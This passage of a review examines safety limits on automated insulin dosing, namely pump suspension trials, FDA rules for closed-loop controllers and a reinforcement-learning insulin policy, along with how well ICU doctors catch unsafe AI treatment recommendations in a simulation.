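| Outcome | With suspension | Without suspension |
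|---|---|---|
| Night-time low-glucose events per patient per week | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Average size of an event (depth and duration combined, in mg/dL × minutes) | 980 | 1,568 |
| HbA1c after three months | 7.24% | 7.14% |
| Patients with severe hypoglycaemia | 0 of 121 | 4 of 126 |

Events were 32% less frequent and 37.5% smaller. Together, these reductions imply about 57% less total exposure to low glucose at night. Average blood sugar hardly changed. The change in HbA1c differed between the groups by 0.05 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.15), and Bergenstal and colleagues had decided in advance to accept a difference of up to 0.4 points.

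The result for severe hypoglycaemia is less certain, because if the rule had no effect on it, all four cases would still fall in the group without the rule about 7% of the time. The trial also excluded people with more than one severe episode in the previous six months, who might have the most to gain. Participants knew which pump they had, and Medtronic, which makes the pumps, paid for the trial and took part in the analysis.

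The rule reduces low glucose but does not keep glucose above 70. It acts after the sensor reading has reached the threshold, and it cannot remove insulin that the pump has already delivered. Bergenstal and colleagues analysed 1,438 occasions on which the pump stopped for the full two hours at night. At the end of the two hours, glucose was still below 70 in 33% of cases. Two hours after insulin delivery resumed, it was below 70 in 4% and above 200 in 26%. Some patients may have eaten, so the missing insulin may not explain the whole rise.

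The fixed-rule shield that Kwon and colleagues simulated usually reduced time in range, but it could also force the patient to take insulin or eat, whereas the rule in the trial only withholds insulin, and for a limited time. The time limit matters because a long interruption can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. No participant in either group of the trial developed ketoacidosis.

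### Newer insulin systems and what regulators ask

Later pumps act before glucose reaches the limit. According to the review *The Advanced Diabetes Technologies for Reduction of the Frequency of Hypoglycemia*, the MiniMed 640G stops insulin when glucose is less than 70 mg/dL above the user's low limit and the pump predicts that it will be within about 20 mg/dL of that limit in 30 minutes. With a low limit of 70, a user at 130 whose predicted glucose is 88 stops receiving insulin while her glucose is still normal. The pump resumes delivery at the programmed rate after at most two hours. Another review, *Combining continuous glucose monitoring and insulin pumps*, concludes that Medtronic's threshold rule led to less low glucose in trials but slightly more high glucose.

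Most commercial systems now adjust background insulin automatically, but users still have to announce meals, according to *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery*, a systematic review by Ibrahim, Beneyto and colleagues (2026). The review lists a maximum bolus and limits on insulin on board among the safety layers that a fully automated system needs, because a falsely detected meal could otherwise lead to an unnecessary dose.

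Missing sensor readings led to much more low glucose in simulations by Zhang and colleagues, so any rule that relies on a sensor also needs a safe response when the readings stop. US federal regulations classify software that calculates insulin doses and commands a connected pump to deliver them as an interoperable automated glycaemic controller (21 CFR 862.1356). The manufacturer must show that treatment stays safe when communication with the sensor or pump fails and when it resumes. The regulation doesn't set a maximum dose. The manufacturer chooses the limits and must support the device's performance with clinical data from people like its intended users.

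FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers a broader group of devices, which measure a patient's condition and adjust treatment without waiting for a person. It advises manufacturers applying to sell them on design, non-clinical testing, animal studies and labelling. The FDA describes this advice as nonbinding. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that the final version added examples of devices and risks, and that the agency does not expect every consideration to apply to every device.

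### Learned insulin policies in people

Ibrahim and colleagues reviewed 69 studies of algorithms for type 1 diabetes that work without users announcing meals. Forty-four studies tested insulin dosing, and 14 of those included real patients. Just two systems used reinforcement learning to choose doses, and both had been tested only in simulation, where they kept glucose in range 89.6% and 71.2% of the time.

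Machine learning has been used with patients in another role, detecting meals and estimating their size. In one small trial of a neural network that did this, time in range in the four hours after an unannounced meal was 9.1 percentage points higher than with a system that automates only background insulin. The review gives the number of participants as nine in its text and 15 in a table. It covers only systems without meal announcements and excluded some clinical trials, so it may have missed learned controllers in other settings.

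One learned policy that doctors have used with patients adjusts insulin injections for people in hospital with type 2 diabetes. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, trained it on the records of 12,981 patients in Shanghai. They first fitted a model that predicts a patient's glucose and then trained the policy to minimise

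$$L=L_{\text{records}}+\varepsilon_1L_{\text{model}}+\varepsilon_2L_{\text{imitation}}$$

The first term favours doses that preceded good glucose values in the records, and the second favours doses that lead to good values in the model. The third penalises differences from the doses that doctors gave, and Wang and colleagues rely on it to keep doses in a clinically reasonable range. The reward also penalises low glucose, with a value of −1 for any reading below 70 mg/dL, and both penalties are soft constraints.

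The policy can recommend 1 to 40 units, with the same cap for every patient. The range doesn't appear to include zero, so a doctor who thought a patient should skip a dose would have to reject the recommendation. A predictive filter built on the same glucose model would need a wide margin, because the model's average error was 2.1 to 2.3 mmol/L, or about 40 mg/dL. Kwon and colleagues used a margin of 10 mg/dL.

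Sixteen patients took part in the trial, for up to five days each. Wang and colleagues excluded people who had ketoacidosis, were pregnant or were due to have surgery, among others. Patients ate standard meals, and their other diabetes drugs stayed the same. Staff measured glucose seven times a day. The responsible doctor confirmed the doses twice a day and could reject any. The doctors adopted 90.2% of the recommendations.

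Average glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L (200 to 155 mg/dL) between the first and last 24 hours. Time in range rose from 61.4% to 85.5%, while time below range barely changed (1.2% and 1.3%). No patient had severe hypoglycaemia, but with only 16 patients, the true risk of a severe episode during such a stay could be as high as 17% at the 95% confidence level.

The trial had no control group, so it cannot show whether the policy did better than doctors would have done alone. Wang and colleagues had assumed when planning it that glucose would fall by about 2.5 mmol/L, based on earlier patients whose doctors had adjusted their insulin, and the observed fall was 2.5. This suggests that the policy and doctors together did about as well as doctors usually do, which is encouraging for a first trial but not evidence of an improvement.

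The results also reflect the policy and the doctors' check combined. Without that check, patients would have received the 9.8% of recommendations that doctors did not adopt, with unknown effects. In an earlier test, three specialists reviewed the policy's plans twice, at least two weeks apart. The share they adopted rose by 31%, to 77.5%. Wang and colleagues interpret this as growing trust. But if doctors become more willing to accept recommendations that have not improved, their check becomes weaker.

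### Doctors as the last filter

It is hard to study how well doctors catch dangerous recommendations with real patients, so Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, used a simulated ward with a mannequin, working monitors and a researcher who played the nurse. Thirty-eight intensive care doctors each treated six patients with sepsis. For each patient, the doctor chose doses of fluid and vasopressor, saw a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI system, and could then change the doses. Finally, the doctor said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

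The researchers wrote all the recommendations themselves, without using a learned policy. Each doctor received six, including two unsafe ones that recommended far too much or too little of one or both drugs. The researchers told the doctors that the system had done well on past records but had not been tested prospectively.

Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations. The 92% in the paper's abstract also includes cases where the doctor asked for a senior opinion instead of stopping the recommendation. A senior colleague would probably have stopped most of these, but the experiment did not test that. Of the 76 unsafe recommendations, about 13 would have gone ahead without a senior colleague's help, and about 6 even if every request for help had led to a stop.

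Real systems may produce errors that are harder to spot. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that the extreme doses in their study may have inflated the stopping rate. The doctors also had no time pressure and no other patients to look after.

Doctors also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. A third of the recommendations in the experiment were unsafe, but unsafe ones would be much rarer in a usable system. If 10 of 1,000 recommendations were unsafe and doctors behaved as they did here, they would stop about 8 of the 10 unsafe ones and 287 of the 990 safe ones. About 97% of the recommendations they stopped would be safe. Doctors would probably not keep intervening this often. As they learned that the system was usually right, they might stop fewer safe recommendations and miss more unsafe ones.

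Doctors may stop some advice that is unusual but correct. Lyons and colleagues describe a patient with poor kidney function whose doctors had deliberately prescribed an antibiotic to be given over three hours. The nurses assumed this was a mistake and gave it over a few minutes, as usual. The reason was in the patient's notes, which the nurses had not read. A learned policy that improves on current practice will sometimes recommend unusual doses, so doctors need to see the reason for them.

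However, explanations did not seem to help in the simulation. The AI screen showed four kinds, including the measurements that had most influenced the recommendation and the predicted effect on mortality. The 19 doctors with usable eye-tracking data looked at this screen 37% more often when the advice was unsafe, but they did not look significantly more at the explanations. They also did not look back at the patient's chart or monitor more often to find out what was wrong.

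Experience mainly affected how often doctors asked for help. Junior doctors, with less than five years in intensive care, asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases, and senior doctors in 28%. Festor and colleagues report that junior doctors stopped 79% of unsafe recommendations and senior doctors 83%, a difference that was not significant. (These figures don't fit the overall rate of 83%, which should lie between them.) In one unsafe case per doctor, the nurse made three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, gave in and accepted the unsafe recommendation. A hospital that relies on junior doctors to check recommendations at night therefore needs to have a senior colleague available. The same applies when a filter finds no permitted treatment and refers the decision to a doctor.

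A doctor can also reject a recommendation and still be influenced by it. Festor and colleagues measured how far each doctor moved from the original dose towards the recommended one, as a share of the distance between them:

$$\frac{\text{final dose}-\text{original dose}}{\text{recommended dose}-\text{original dose}}$$

This share did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. Because unsafe doses were further from what doctors had planned, the same share can mean a larger change. Vasopressor doses shifted by an average of 0.08 µg/kg/min after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice. The larger shift is substantial compared with the range of 0.1 to 0.2 that Fang and colleagues call typical. A filter that removes an extreme dose before it appears on the screen would prevent this effect, whereas a doctor can reject the dose only after seeing it.
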